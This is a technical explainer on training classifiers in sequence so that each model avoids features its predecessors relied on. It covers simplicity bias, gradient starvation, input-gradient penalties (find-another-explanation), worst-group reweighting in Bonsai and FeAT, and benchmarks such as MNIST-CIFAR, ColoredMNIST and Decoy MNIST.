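# Training models in sequence so that each avoids the features its predecessors used

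## Why a trained model leaves predictive features unused

A trained neural network often relies on one easy regularity in the data and ignores the rest, including some that predict the answer equally well. Techniques for training models in sequence address this. A researcher trains one model, identifies the regularities it relied on, blocks them, and trains another, repeating the process until nothing predictive is left in the data.

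The tasks here are classification tasks, in which the network receives an input, such as a photograph, and outputs a label, such as "bird". A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. The field has no more precise general definition, so researchers tend to demonstrate the effect on half-artificial images whose features the experimenter chooses, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). *Ordinary training* (researchers usually write ERM, for empirical risk minimization) adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss on the training examples, with no added penalty or constraint, so the network can use any feature that lowers the loss.

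Some predictive features are *shortcuts*, which correlate with the label in the training data but aren't part of the intended task. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, give the example of a network that recognizes birds by the blue sky behind them. It does well on new photographs from the same collection but fails on a bird in a kitchen. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* measures this failure by testing the model on data whose feature-label correlations differ from those in training. If bird shape and blue sky predict the label equally well, the training set contains no information about which of them the task is about, so the choice depends on the training procedure. Gradient training tends to rely on the easiest predictive feature and neglect harder ones, which is called *simplicity bias*.

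### How one feature uses up the gradient

Part of the reason is that the loss flattens as the network becomes more confident in correct predictions. In a two-class problem, let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the sign of the network's output *f(x)* give the predicted class. The cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−*m*)), where the margin *m* = *y·f(x)* is positive when the prediction is correct and larger when the network is more confident in it. The slope of this loss has size 1/(1 + exp(*m*)), which falls from 0.5 at *m* = 0 to below 0.007 at *m* = 5.

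Each weight's update is a sum over examples, with each example's contribution multiplied by the slope of the loss at that example's margin. If the network learns one feature early, the margins rise on all examples that carry it, and the slope for those examples falls close to zero. This shrinks their contribution to every weight's update, including the updates to weights that could have come to detect a second feature. The second feature still predicts the label, but almost no gradient is left for learning to detect it.

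*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the name *gradient starvation* for this effect, in a setting where one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) then proved a version of it. The paper treats a very wide network as linear in its weights and splits what the network responds to into separate directions, each with a strength. It shows that when two directions are coupled, increasing the strength of the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers only two classes and two directions.

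"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" shows how a network can leave a useful feature unused. It describes a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization, the Adam optimizer and a different architecture all failed to restore the curve. A penalty on the size of the network's outputs restored it, because the penalty restrains the stronger feature and lets the weaker one grow. This remedy works within a single training run and doesn't involve a sequence of models.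 The paper also notes that leaving weaker features unlearned can help when the test data share the dominant feature, because the network has less to overfit.

Starvation explains why the second feature goes unused, but not why a particular feature is learned first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A coordinate that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a "slab" coordinate, where the classes alternate in bands along the axis, needs more. Five bands, for example, need four pieces.

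One proof covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on data that contain a one-piece coordinate and a three-band slab, both perfectly predictive, along with many coordinates of noise. In the slab, the negative class sits at 0 and the positive class at +1 or −1 with equal chance. The slab's average is therefore zero in both classes, so small weights on it barely reduce the loss at the start, while the weights on the one-piece coordinate grow steadily from the first step. The proof uses the hinge loss, which drops to exactly zero once the margin reaches 1. By about that time the slab weights have barely left their random starting values, so training stops before the network learns to use the slab. In *d* dimensions, the one-piece weights end up larger than the slab weights by a factor of roughly √*d*.

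### MNIST-CIFAR and ColoredMNIST

Two artificial datasets come up again and again in this literature.

Shah and colleagues built the MNIST-CIFAR dataset by stacking two small pictures into one image, a handwritten digit from MNIST and a colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit zero with an automobile, and the other pairs the digit one with a truck. The dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Either half of an image is enough to determine the label, though the photograph is harder to classify. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, reaches 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

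To test which half of the image a network uses, researchers shuffled one half across the test images, which breaks its link to the label, and checked whether the predictions got worse. They tested four well-known image networks on three choices of digit and object classes, scoring each by the area under a curve, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score stayed at 1.00 when the photographs were shuffled but fell to between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were, so the networks used only the digit. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found the same with a different network trained to predict CIFAR's labels, whose test predictions matched the digit about 99% of the time.

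Shah and colleagues tried the obvious remedies without success, though they did not test all of them on images. On MNIST-CIFAR they tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered by small worst-case perturbations. This made the networks much more robust to such perturbations, but they relied on the photograph no more than before. The other attempts used the synthetic coordinates. A network 2,000 units wide still relied on one easy coordinate when 249 slabs were also available. Changing the optimizer, activation function, dropout, weight decay or scale of the initial weights made no difference. Ensembles of three, five and ten separately trained networks did not help when the easy coordinate was noisy, because every member relied on it and they all made the same mistakes. Teney and colleagues later filled part of this gap in the image tests, using collages of four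 image blocks. In each of their baseline experiments, all 32 models used only the digit.

Shah and colleagues started training from a network that already relied on slabs, then added the easy coordinate to the data. The network kept some of its reliance on the slabs, but even with the most favourable start it drifted toward the easy coordinate. This suggests that an easy feature has to be blocked throughout training.

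ColoredMNIST, a main test in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022), poses a different problem. The task is to classify whether a coloured digit is below five. Because of deliberate label noise, the digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time, in both training and test data. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only about 10% of the time in the test set. A model that relies on colour therefore scores around 85% in training and 10% at test, while one that relies on shape can score at most 75%. In practice, a network that sees only the shape gets 72.1%.

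Ordinary training works as it should on ColoredMNIST, unlike on MNIST-CIFAR. Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, with odds of at least 4 to 1 of being right, against 3 to 1 for shape. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the best guess when colour and shape disagree is to follow colour, so knowing the shape can change the confidence of a prediction but not its direction. A method that learns to rely on shape on this dataset therefore goes against the training data, and the reason for preferring shape has to come from outside the data.

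### Which feature comes first

The results of 2020 read as if networks always take the simplest feature on offer. The current view is more conditional. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible, where the description has to include the model itself. For a model *p* and *N* training examples, the expected cost, leaving out a part that is the same for every model, is

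cost(*p*) = *L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*)

*L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to specify the model, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. The estimate of *L* comes from how much loss a network accumulates before it has seen enough examples to settle, so "simple" here means learnable from few examples.

It follows that a network should drop a cheap shortcut *s* for a costlier and more accurate feature *c* once

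*N* > (*L*(*c*) − *L*(*s*)) / (*D*(*s*) − *D*(*c*))

In a made-up example, if the shortcut takes 200 bits to specify and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while the better feature takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1 per label, the switch to the better feature comes at 4,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on a variant of ColoredMNIST with a third feature, a small watermark whose patterns a network can only memorize. They varied how reliable and how complex the features were, computed the predicted switch points, and trained networks on datasets of many sizes to find the actual ones. Predicted and observed points correlated at 0.976, though the networks shifted gradually and the theory predicts abrupt switches. More data did not always help. Past a certain size, the networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermark, which predicts better in training but is useless elsewhere. The theory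 so far compares only models that use entirely separate features, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks, with many partly predictive features that interact, may not separate so cleanly.

An older result doesn't quite fit this. Shah and colleagues trained networks on 40,000 examples with one easy coordinate that predicted the label 95% of the time and 49 slabs that always predicted it. That was enough data to learn the slabs when the easy coordinate was absent. With it present, the networks relied on it and stuck at about 95% test accuracy, even at the best of 180 training settings. Perhaps 40,000 examples fell short of the switch point, but nobody seems to have checked. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit already predicts every label, so *D*(*s*) is practically zero, and the formula implies that no amount of data of the same kind will make a network use the photograph. *From the Loss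 Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) still starts from this dataset and the same list of failed remedies.

### The loop

If neither more data nor a better optimizer will surface the neglected feature, one can take the easy feature away and train again. The methods in this family share a loop:

1. Train a model, the first time by ordinary training.
2. Find out which features it used.
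3. Block those features for whatever comes next.
4. Train a new model under the block.
5. Decide whether the new model still predicts well enough to justify going on, and if so return to step 2.

One *round* consists of training a model under the current constraints and recording what it used. The methods differ mostly in their *blocking rule*, of which there are four main kinds. A gradient penalty raises the new model's loss when its output is sensitive to the same parts of the input as an earlier model's. Reweighting gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong, so that the features those models used no longer help. Projection removes the directions that earlier models used from the new model's weights or internal representation. Forced disagreement rewards the new model for predictions that differ from its predecessors' on unlabelled inputs, while still requiring it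 to fit the labelled ones.

This method resembles boosting, a much older technique that also trains models in sequence. In boosting, each new model concentrates on the errors of the models so far, and the final predictor is a weighted sum of them all. The aim is to reduce the error of that sum, so a later model can use a feature that an earlier one used. Some versions reweight the examples so that the latest model does no better than chance on them. That rules out an immediate repeat, but the same feature can return a round or two later. Boosting also needs errors to work on. On MNIST-CIFAR the first network makes practically none, so boosting would stop there, while the loop above would go on to train a second model.

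Reweighting is closer to boosting than the other blocking rules are. Zhang and colleagues group the training examples by whether each earlier model classified them correctly, then train the next model to do well on its worst group. A second model that relied on colour would fail on every example where colour had misled the first, so this requirement blocks that feature. The method still depends on the earlier models making mistakes. If the first model is perfect on both the training and the validation data, Zhang and colleagues stop there, because they take its features to hold across every training set. A model that uses the digit in MNIST-CIFAR meets that condition, so their procedure would end after one round with the photograph unused.

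## Penalizing the input gradients that earlier models relied on

A gradient penalty can block a feature even when the earlier model makes no mistakes, because it needs only a record of which parts of the input that model responds to. The *input gradient*, which is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each number in the input, provides this record. If brightening a pixel slightly would change the prediction a lot, the entry for that pixel is large. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used input gradients both to find out what a model had learned and to train the next model to avoid it. They called this procedure "find-another-explanation".

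### The loss and the mask

The procedure relies on a mask *A*, a table of zeros and ones with a row for each training example and a column for each number in the input. A one marks an entry that the model should not respond to. The loss has three parts:

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here *n* runs over the examples, *k* over the classes and *j* over the entries of the input *x*. The label *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, *p*ₙₖ is the predicted probability, and the θᵢ are the network's weights. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second penalizes the squared input gradient wherever the mask is 1, which discourages the model from being sensitive to those entries. The third is weight decay, which keeps the weights small. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

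Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on masked input entries rather than enlarge them on the others. A good model can have small gradients even on relevant entries when an example lies far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. The penalty is soft, so a model can still use a masked entry if doing so lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty. Ross and colleagues preferred this to deleting the entry because even masks that people draw can be imprecise.

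The middle part uses log probabilities summed over all classes, which worked best in their tests. The two-class case suggests why. Let *p* be the probability of one class and *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) its log-odds. The gradient of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of *z*, while the gradient of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2*p*) times the gradient of *z*. At *p* = 0.99, the first factor is about 0.01 and the second is −0.98. A penalty on the gradient of *p* would therefore have little effect on confidently classified examples, which make up most of the data late in training. The summed version has no effect at *p* = 0.5, where its factor is zero.

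If an expert knows which features are misleading, the expert can fill in the mask. Find-another-explanation fills it in from the models themselves:

1. Train model 1 with a mask of zeros, so that the middle part of the loss vanishes.
2. For each training example, compute model 1's input gradient and mark every entry whose size is at least a fraction *c* of the largest entry.
3. Train model 2 with these marks as the mask.
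4. Find model 2's large entries in the same way, add them to the existing marks, train model 3, and continue.

If *c* = 0.67 and an example's gradient entries have sizes 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.6, so the mask marks the first two. Because the mask is a union over all rounds, an entry stays marked once any model has relied on it. Model 3 therefore can't simply go back to what model 1 used, whereas a later model in boosting can.

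Ross and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and set λ₂ to 0.0001. In most experiments λ₁ was 1,000, which made the first two terms of the loss similar in size. The cutoff *c* was usually 0.67, which kept 2% to 5% of the gradient entries, or 16 to 39 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

### Two rules in a toy image

The clearest demonstration uses images of 5 by 5 pixels, where each pixel has one of four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels share one colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. A model can therefore classify perfectly using only the corners or only the top-middle pixels.

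Models trained normally learned the corner rule on every random restart. With λ₁ at 1,000 and the corners masked, model 2 learned the top-middle rule. Model 3, trained with both the corner and top-middle pixels masked, had noisy gradients and did no better than guessing.

This is the result one would hope for in a dataset with exactly two rules, but the third round is weaker evidence than it looks. Ross and colleagues raised λ₁ to 1,000,000 for model 3. A penalty that strong can make the cross-entropy term negligible, in which case the model guesses at random whatever the data contain. They acknowledge that the low accuracy may be misleading for this reason, and rely more on the explanations having stopped changing.

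A related experiment used a hand-made mask on the corners and varied both λ₁ and the number of masked images. Over a wide range of settings, the network learned a hybrid rule that used the corners and the top-middle pixels together. A second model trained with too weak a penalty may therefore still rely on the first model's feature, and this would not show in its accuracy. To switch rules completely, the network needed masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, though 50 masked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

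The toy images also suggest why the first model relies on the corners. Four equal corners can occur in 4 ways and three different colours in 4 · 3 · 2 = 24 ways, so the corner rule may be easier to learn from examples. When Ross and colleagues penalized every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, while ordinary training needed almost 10,000. Penalizing the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. A model penalized for using the first model's features may therefore need more data, and poor accuracy in a later round can mean that the remaining feature is hard to learn rather than absent.

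### Iris-Cancer, Decoy MNIST and 20 Newsgroups

Three further datasets are closer to real data. Two have a misleading feature that Ross and colleagues put there on purpose.

Each of the 100 rows in *Iris-Cancer* combines 4 flower measurements from one standard table with 30 tumour measurements from another, and both sets predict the label. The test removes the flower measurements. *Decoy MNIST* adds a grey 4-by-4 square to a randomly chosen corner of each handwritten digit image. In training, the shade is 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit, so the square reveals the digit. In the test set, the shade is random. *20 Newsgroups* is a collection of online posts with no deliberately added misleading feature, and the task is to tell posts in an atheism group from posts in a Christianity group.

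Ross and colleagues used the unsupervised loop on all three, but human masks only on the first two.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Penalty with a human mask | Loop with no human mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris-Cancer | 92% test accuracy, 81% without the flower columns | Almost the same accuracy with and without the flower columns | Later models have lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy than model 1 |
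| Decoy MNIST | 99.6% training accuracy, 55% test accuracy | Matches the 96% that the same network gets on plain MNIST | Recovers the plain-MNIST level after one iteration |
| 20 Newsgroups | 94% accuracy | Not used | Training accuracy mostly stays high, test accuracy is unstable |

The Decoy MNIST result gives the strongest support for the loop of these results, because the test set directly measures whether the model still depends on the square. The second model avoided the square without anyone having pointed it out, but by the last iteration some models had begun to use it again. Ross and colleagues don't explain this, but the union mask may be part of the reason. Once it covers the digit's strokes as well as the square, the penalty no longer favours one over the other, and the square is easier to learn.

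On 20 Newsgroups, the words the models associated with each newsgroup changed from round to round and mostly remained sensible. This is weak evidence that the models differ usefully, because the dataset has no test that distinguishes models relying on one set of words from models relying on another.

### When the first model already uses everything

The loop assumes that the first model leaves some useful features unused. Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), gives a simple case in which this assumption fails. All points in one class have two positive coordinates and all points in the other have two negative ones, so either coordinate is enough to classify them. The first network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both. Its gradient has two entries of similar size on every example, and both pass the cutoff, so the mask is all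 ones after one round. The next model is then penalized equally for all its input gradients, which gives it no reason to prefer one coordinate.

This kind of blending was common in the follow-up paper by Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*. They built data with eight coordinates and four rules, each using its own pair of coordinates, and trained four standard non-neural classifiers. All four classifiers reached at least 99% accuracy on the training data. On the wider input space, where the rules disagree, they matched any single rule only 47% to 77% of the time, because they had learned a mixture of the rules. Neural networks also learned mixtures.

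The loop therefore works best where simplicity bias is strong. If one feature is much easier to learn than the others, the first model uses it alone and the mask blocks only that feature. If several features are about equally easy, the first model mixes them and the mask blocks them all. To address this, both 2018 works train the models at the same time instead of in sequence, and penalize similarity between their gradients.

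### Zero gradient, full dependence

The penalty controls the gradient only at the training examples, so a model can be flat at those points and still vary between them. For example, if a shortcut *x* is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, a model that outputs cos(π*x*) has zero slope at both values and therefore zero penalty, yet its output changes from +1 to −1 between the classes. The square in Decoy MNIST has only ten shades in training, so a model whose output is a staircase function of the shade, with a flat step at each of those ten, would also have zero penalty.

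Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, proved that the output of a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, can still change with the shortcut even if its slope along the shortcut is zero at every training point. Only a strong preference for smooth functions keeps that change small. They saw the same effect in a small network on two-dimensional data. Without weight decay, the decision boundary ran parallel to the shortcut's axis at each training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it.

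Smoothing also flattens the model's response to the features it should use. Heo and colleagues built a harder Decoy MNIST in which the digit and the decoy each fill half the image and swap places at random. With a correct mask on the decoy half, the gradient penalty raised average test accuracy from 15.1% to 72.5%, but accuracy on the worst digit was only 46.2%. In the median training image, the gradient on the decoy was still about a quarter the size of the gradient on the digit, although both were small. Another option is to train on images in which an algorithm has changed the masked pixels in the most damaging way it can find. This gave an average accuracy of 67.6% alone and 96.9% when combined with the gradient penalty.

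More recent work has addressed the same weakness by penalizing the gradient over a whole neighbourhood of each example. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, compared this with the 2017 loss. On their version of Decoy MNIST, ordinary training averaged 63.9% accuracy, the 2017 loss 92.2%, and their strongest variant 97.0%. They also tested photographs of skin lesions, in which many of the harmless lesions appear next to a coloured patch that a network can use as a shortcut. On these, the 2017 loss raised accuracy on the worst group from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered the average from 82.0% to 72.5%. The neighbourhood variants improved both figures.

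These studies supplied the correct mask in advance, an advantage that find-another-explanation lacks. Another difficulty affects the loop more directly, because the loop judges each new model by its gradients: a penalty may improve a model's explanation without much changing which features the model uses. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this on networks trained to recognize clothing items on photographic backgrounds, with one of three shortcuts added (a coloured patch, a background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image). Penalties on the explanation improved its match with the clothing item by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points on average, even though Dembinsky and colleagues picked the penalty strength that did best on those images. Training on images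 with the background removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average.

A second model whose gradients avoid the masked entries may therefore still depend on the masked feature. Ross and colleagues ruled this out for Decoy MNIST with accuracy tests, at least in the second round, but on data with no such test, a user has only the changed explanations as evidence. A safer check is to shuffle the first model's feature across examples, as Shah and colleagues did with the two halves of their images, and see whether the new model's predictions get worse.

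### Setting the strength of the penalty

The usual method of picking the value with the best accuracy on held-out data fails for λ₁, because held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, and a model that uses it scores best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are about equal in size. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

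The rule gives only a starting value. The toy images needed a much larger one in the third round, while on Decoy MNIST a penalty a few orders of magnitude above the cross-entropy made the results erratic. The thesis also describes a two-dimensional problem where a penalty far larger than the cross-entropy led training to set the gradients to zero in odd places, usually near the edges of the data, instead of producing a sensible boundary.

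Soft penalties can also fail for reasons that tuning does not fix. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) compared several penalties on synthetic data with a known shortcut. The penalties worked in linear models but not in neural networks, even when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. They also failed when the shortcut was correlated with unknown concepts. The penalties included standard ones such as L2, so the result applies to gradient masks only by analogy. But sequential training is meant to find unknown features, which puts it in the harder case, where the concepts are unknown.

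### Pixels and concepts

A mask marks entries of the input, but the features people care about are usually properties like shape, colour or size. A mask can still separate out a feature in Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut is in one corner, and in MNIST-CIFAR, where each feature has its own half of the image.

In ColoredMNIST, colour and shape can depend on the same input entries. Each pixel has a red value *r* and a green value *g*, and the digit is drawn in one of the two colours. A colour model can compute *r* − *g* at the digit's pixels, with gradient entries of +1 and −1, while a shape model can compute *r* + *g* there, with entries of +1 and +1. The mask ignores the sign of each entry, so blocking the colour model's entries also blocks the shape model's.

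Other shortcuts aren't explicit inputs, so there is no direct gradient to penalize. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) describes this problem in systems that grade learners' spoken English and are built on an encoder network. *Right for the Right Reasons* had already noted a milder problem, that masks are hard to specify when individual inputs, such as single pixels, mean little.

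The penalty can also fail because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. All 16 pixels of the grey square in Decoy MNIST have the same shade, and any one of them reveals the digit. If model 1 relies mainly on ten of them, model 2 can read the shade from the other six and still count as different. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez found this problem when they trained image models together. Two models could use alternate pixels and have unrelated gradients while relying on the same feature. A model could also have enormous gradients at pixels that never change across the dataset, which made its overall gradient look unlike the other model's without affecting any training prediction.

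Ross's 2018 thesis moves the penalty from pixels to a learned description of the image. An autoencoder first learns to compress each image into a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. If each number corresponds to one concept, penalizing the gradients with respect to those numbers blocks a concept rather than a set of pixels. The thesis tests this on images of white squares. In the training images, small squares always had dark backgrounds and large squares had light ones. An ordinary classifier mixed the two cues and scored about 75% on each of two test sets, one where only size predicted the label and one where only background did. Two classifiers trained with the penalty on the compressed numbers each used a different cue, so each was nearly perfect on one test set and at chance on the other.

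That experiment is limited evidence about the sequential loop because the two classifiers trained at the same time, using the similarity penalty, and Ross used supervision to make the autoencoder separate size from background. The 2018 paper with Pan and Doshi-Velez drops the supervision and uses images of simple shapes that vary in size and position. The classifiers then separated horizontal from vertical position almost perfectly but had more trouble isolating size, which the autoencoder had mixed up with position.

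## Reweighting the examples that earlier models got right or wrong

In ColoredMNIST, a gradient mask can't separate colour from shape, but the mistakes of a model that classifies by colour can. Colour indicates the wrong class in every image that model gets wrong, while shape is as reliable as in the other images.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues turned this into a method called Rich Feature Construction, or Bonsai. Its discovery phase trains a series of models on groups of examples defined by the earlier models' mistakes, and its synthesis phase merges those models into one network.

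### Worst-group training

In round 1, Bonsai trains a model *f*₁ in the ordinary way on all the training data. It then splits the data into a group *A*₁ that *f*₁ classifies correctly and a group *B*₁ that it gets wrong. In round 2, a new network *f*₂ starts from random weights and minimizes

max over groups *g* of (1/|*g*|) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)

where the sum runs over the examples (*x*, *y*) in group *g*, |*g*| is the number of those examples, and ℓ is the loss on one example. This is *worst-group training* (researchers often write DRO, for distributionally robust optimization). Each training step computes the average loss of every group and adjusts the weights to lower the largest one. Because these are averages, a group of 100 examples has as much influence as a group of 10,000.

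The predictions of *f*₂ split the examples again, into *A*₂ and *B*₂, and *f*₃ trains on the four overlapping groups from both splits. In round *k* there are 2(*k* − 1) groups, and each example belongs to *k* − 1 of them. The user fixes the number of rounds in advance.

The correctly classified examples have to stay in the training set as a group. If *f*₂ trained on *B*₁ alone in ColoredMNIST, it could learn to reverse the colour rule, which gives the right answer on every image in *B*₁ but the wrong answer on every image in *A*₁. Including *A*₁ rules this out.

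Each round also has to stop before the network overfits, and Zhang and colleagues use held-out data to judge when. A large network can memorize the labels of a small group, which lowers the worst-group loss without the network learning any new feature. Memorizing would also be a problem in round 1, because a model that fits every training example leaves *B*₁ empty. On ColoredMNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained round 1 for 50 passes through the data and round 2 for 500.

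### Two features and four groups

If one pools the two training sets of ColoredMNIST, colour matches the label on 85% of the images and shape matches it on 75%. Suppose that the two cues err independently of each other, given the label. The images then fall into four kinds:

| | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape wrong | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Round 1 learns colour, the better cue, so *A*₁ is the left column and *B*₁ the right column. The error rates of a few simple rules show what happens next:

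| Rule | *A*₁ (colour right) | *B*₁ (colour wrong) | *A*₂ (shape right) | *B*₂ (shape wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 0% | 100% | 15% | 15% |
| Reverse colour | 100% | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Follow shape | 25% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In round 2 only the first two groups exist. A model that predicts from colour misclassifies all of *B*₁, while one that predicts from shape misclassifies a quarter of each group, so shape gives the lower worst-group error.

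No mixture of the two cues does better than shape alone. Any rule built from them comes down to two numbers: *a*, the probability of following the cues when they agree, and *b*, the probability of following shape when they disagree. The accuracies on the two groups are

*A*₁: 0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *b*)

*B*₁: 0.75*b* + 0.25(1 − *a*)

Their sum is 0.5 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*, which is at most 1.5, so the lower one is at most 75%. Following shape (*a* = *b* = 1) reaches that limit.

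If round 2 learns shape, the round 3 model can beat 50% on the worst of the four groups only by using something other than colour and shape. A rule built from those two cues exceeds 50% on *A*₁ only if 3(*a* − ½) is larger than *b* − ½, and on *B*₁ only if 3(*b* − ½) is larger than *a* − ½. Both conditions can hold only if *a* and *b* are each above ½. Such a rule follows the cues more often than not when they agree and follows shape more often than not when they disagree, so it errs more than half the time in *B*₂, where shape is always wrong.

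The argument depends on how much the images where shape fails overlap with those where colour fails. The round 2 model can still use shape because shape is right on 75% of the images where colour fails. If shape and colour failed on the same images, the split would block both, much as a gradient mask does when the first model mixes two features.

### What a lower worst-group loss proves

Zhang and colleagues also give a general reason why success in a later round means that the network has found something new. Let Φ(*x*) be the list of features that a network computes from an input, let *w* be the weights of a final linear layer that reads them, and let *C*ᵢ(Φ, *w*) be the average loss on group *i*. Let Φ_old be all the features from the rounds so far. Then compare

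*R*_old = min over *w* of maxᵢ *C*ᵢ(Φ_old, *w*)

*R*_new = min over *w* and Φ of maxᵢ *C*ᵢ(Φ, *w*)

There is a lowest worst-group loss that a linear layer can reach with the old features. If a network whose features are also trainable reaches a lower loss, its output can't be a linear combination of the old features, so its features must include something else.

In the ColoredMNIST example, the best a linear layer can do on both groups using only colour is to output 50% for each class, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. A network that learns shape and outputs 75% for the class that shape indicates has a loss of 0.75 · ln(1/0.75) + 0.25 · ln(1/0.25), or about 0.562, on both groups. The drop from 0.693 to 0.562 shows that the network learned a feature other than colour in round 2.

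The published derivation takes a longer route, because it starts from reweighting the data. It first looks for the mixture of groups on which the old features do worst:

*R*_rw = max over λ of min over *w* of Σᵢ λᵢ *C*ᵢ(Φ_old, *w*)

where the weights λᵢ are positive and add up to 1. It then trains new features on that worst mixture λ*, which gives a loss *R*′_rw. The loss is convex in *w*, so von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the order of max and min to be swapped, and *R*_rw equals *R*_old. The loss on the worst group is also never smaller than an average over the groups, so *R*_new is at least *R*′_rw. If *R*_new is below *R*_old, it follows that

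*R*′_rw ≤ *R*_new < *R*_old = *R*_rw

and the new features help on the very mixture that was hardest for the old ones. The practical benefit is that nobody has to compute λ* or merge the features after each round. Worst-group training on the accumulated groups is enough, and a single merge at the end suffices.

The test works in only one direction. Because *R*_new can be larger than *R*′_rw, a round may fail to lower the worst-group loss even though useful features remain. "New" is also relative to a linear layer, so the product of two old features counts as new even though a more flexible classifier could compute it from them. The practical algorithm runs a fixed number of rounds and never calculates *R*_old, so a user who wants the guarantee has to fit a linear layer to the old features separately and compare the two losses on held-out data, where memorization doesn't help.

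### Merging the models into one network

After the last round, Bonsai merges the models by *distillation*, training one new network to reproduce their outputs. The new network has a shared body Φ and one linear layer, or head, for each model. Head *k* learns to output what *f*ₖ predicted for each training example, whether or not it was correct.

For each head, the loss is the average over the examples that every model got right plus the average over all the others. Every model outputs the correct label on the first set, so all the heads have the same target there, and those examples can't make the body represent colour and shape separately. In pooled ColoredMNIST, the first set would be about 64% of the images. Averaging the two sets separately raises the weight of the remaining 36% to half of the total.

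The heads are linear for a related reason. If each head were a deep network, the body could pass the image through unchanged and the heads could compute all the features. The distillation loss would be perfect even though the body had learned no features. With linear heads, the body has to represent the features in a form that a single layer can extract.

Merging can lose features. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, a merged network trained with weak weight decay reproduced its predecessors' outputs on 97.4% of held-out images from the training hospitals. With stronger weight decay, this fell to 94.9%. Accuracy at a new hospital also fell, from 78.2% to 75.2%, and varied about three times as much between runs.

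### FeAT: one feature extractor, a new head each round

Bonsai trains a whole network from scratch in every round and another one for the merge. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed a cheaper method called Feature Augmented Training, or FeAT. It keeps one feature extractor φ throughout and gives it a new, randomly initialized linear head *w*ₖ in each round. After each round it splits the training data, as Bonsai does, into examples that the current model got wrong (the augmentation set *D*ᵃ) and examples it got right (the retention set *D*ʳ). The loss in round *k* is

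max over *i* of *L*(*D*ᵢᵃ; *w*ₖ, φ) + λ Σᵢ *L*(*D*ᵢʳ; *w*ᵢ, φ)

where *L* is the average loss on a set, computed with the given head and the shared extractor. The maximum runs over the augmentation sets of all earlier rounds and over the full training set, which serves as the starting set. This part trains the new head to do well where the old ones failed. The sum runs over the retention sets, and each one uses the head from its own round. If a change to φ damages the feature that an old head depends on, that head's loss rises and pushes φ back. The final classifier is the average of all the heads.

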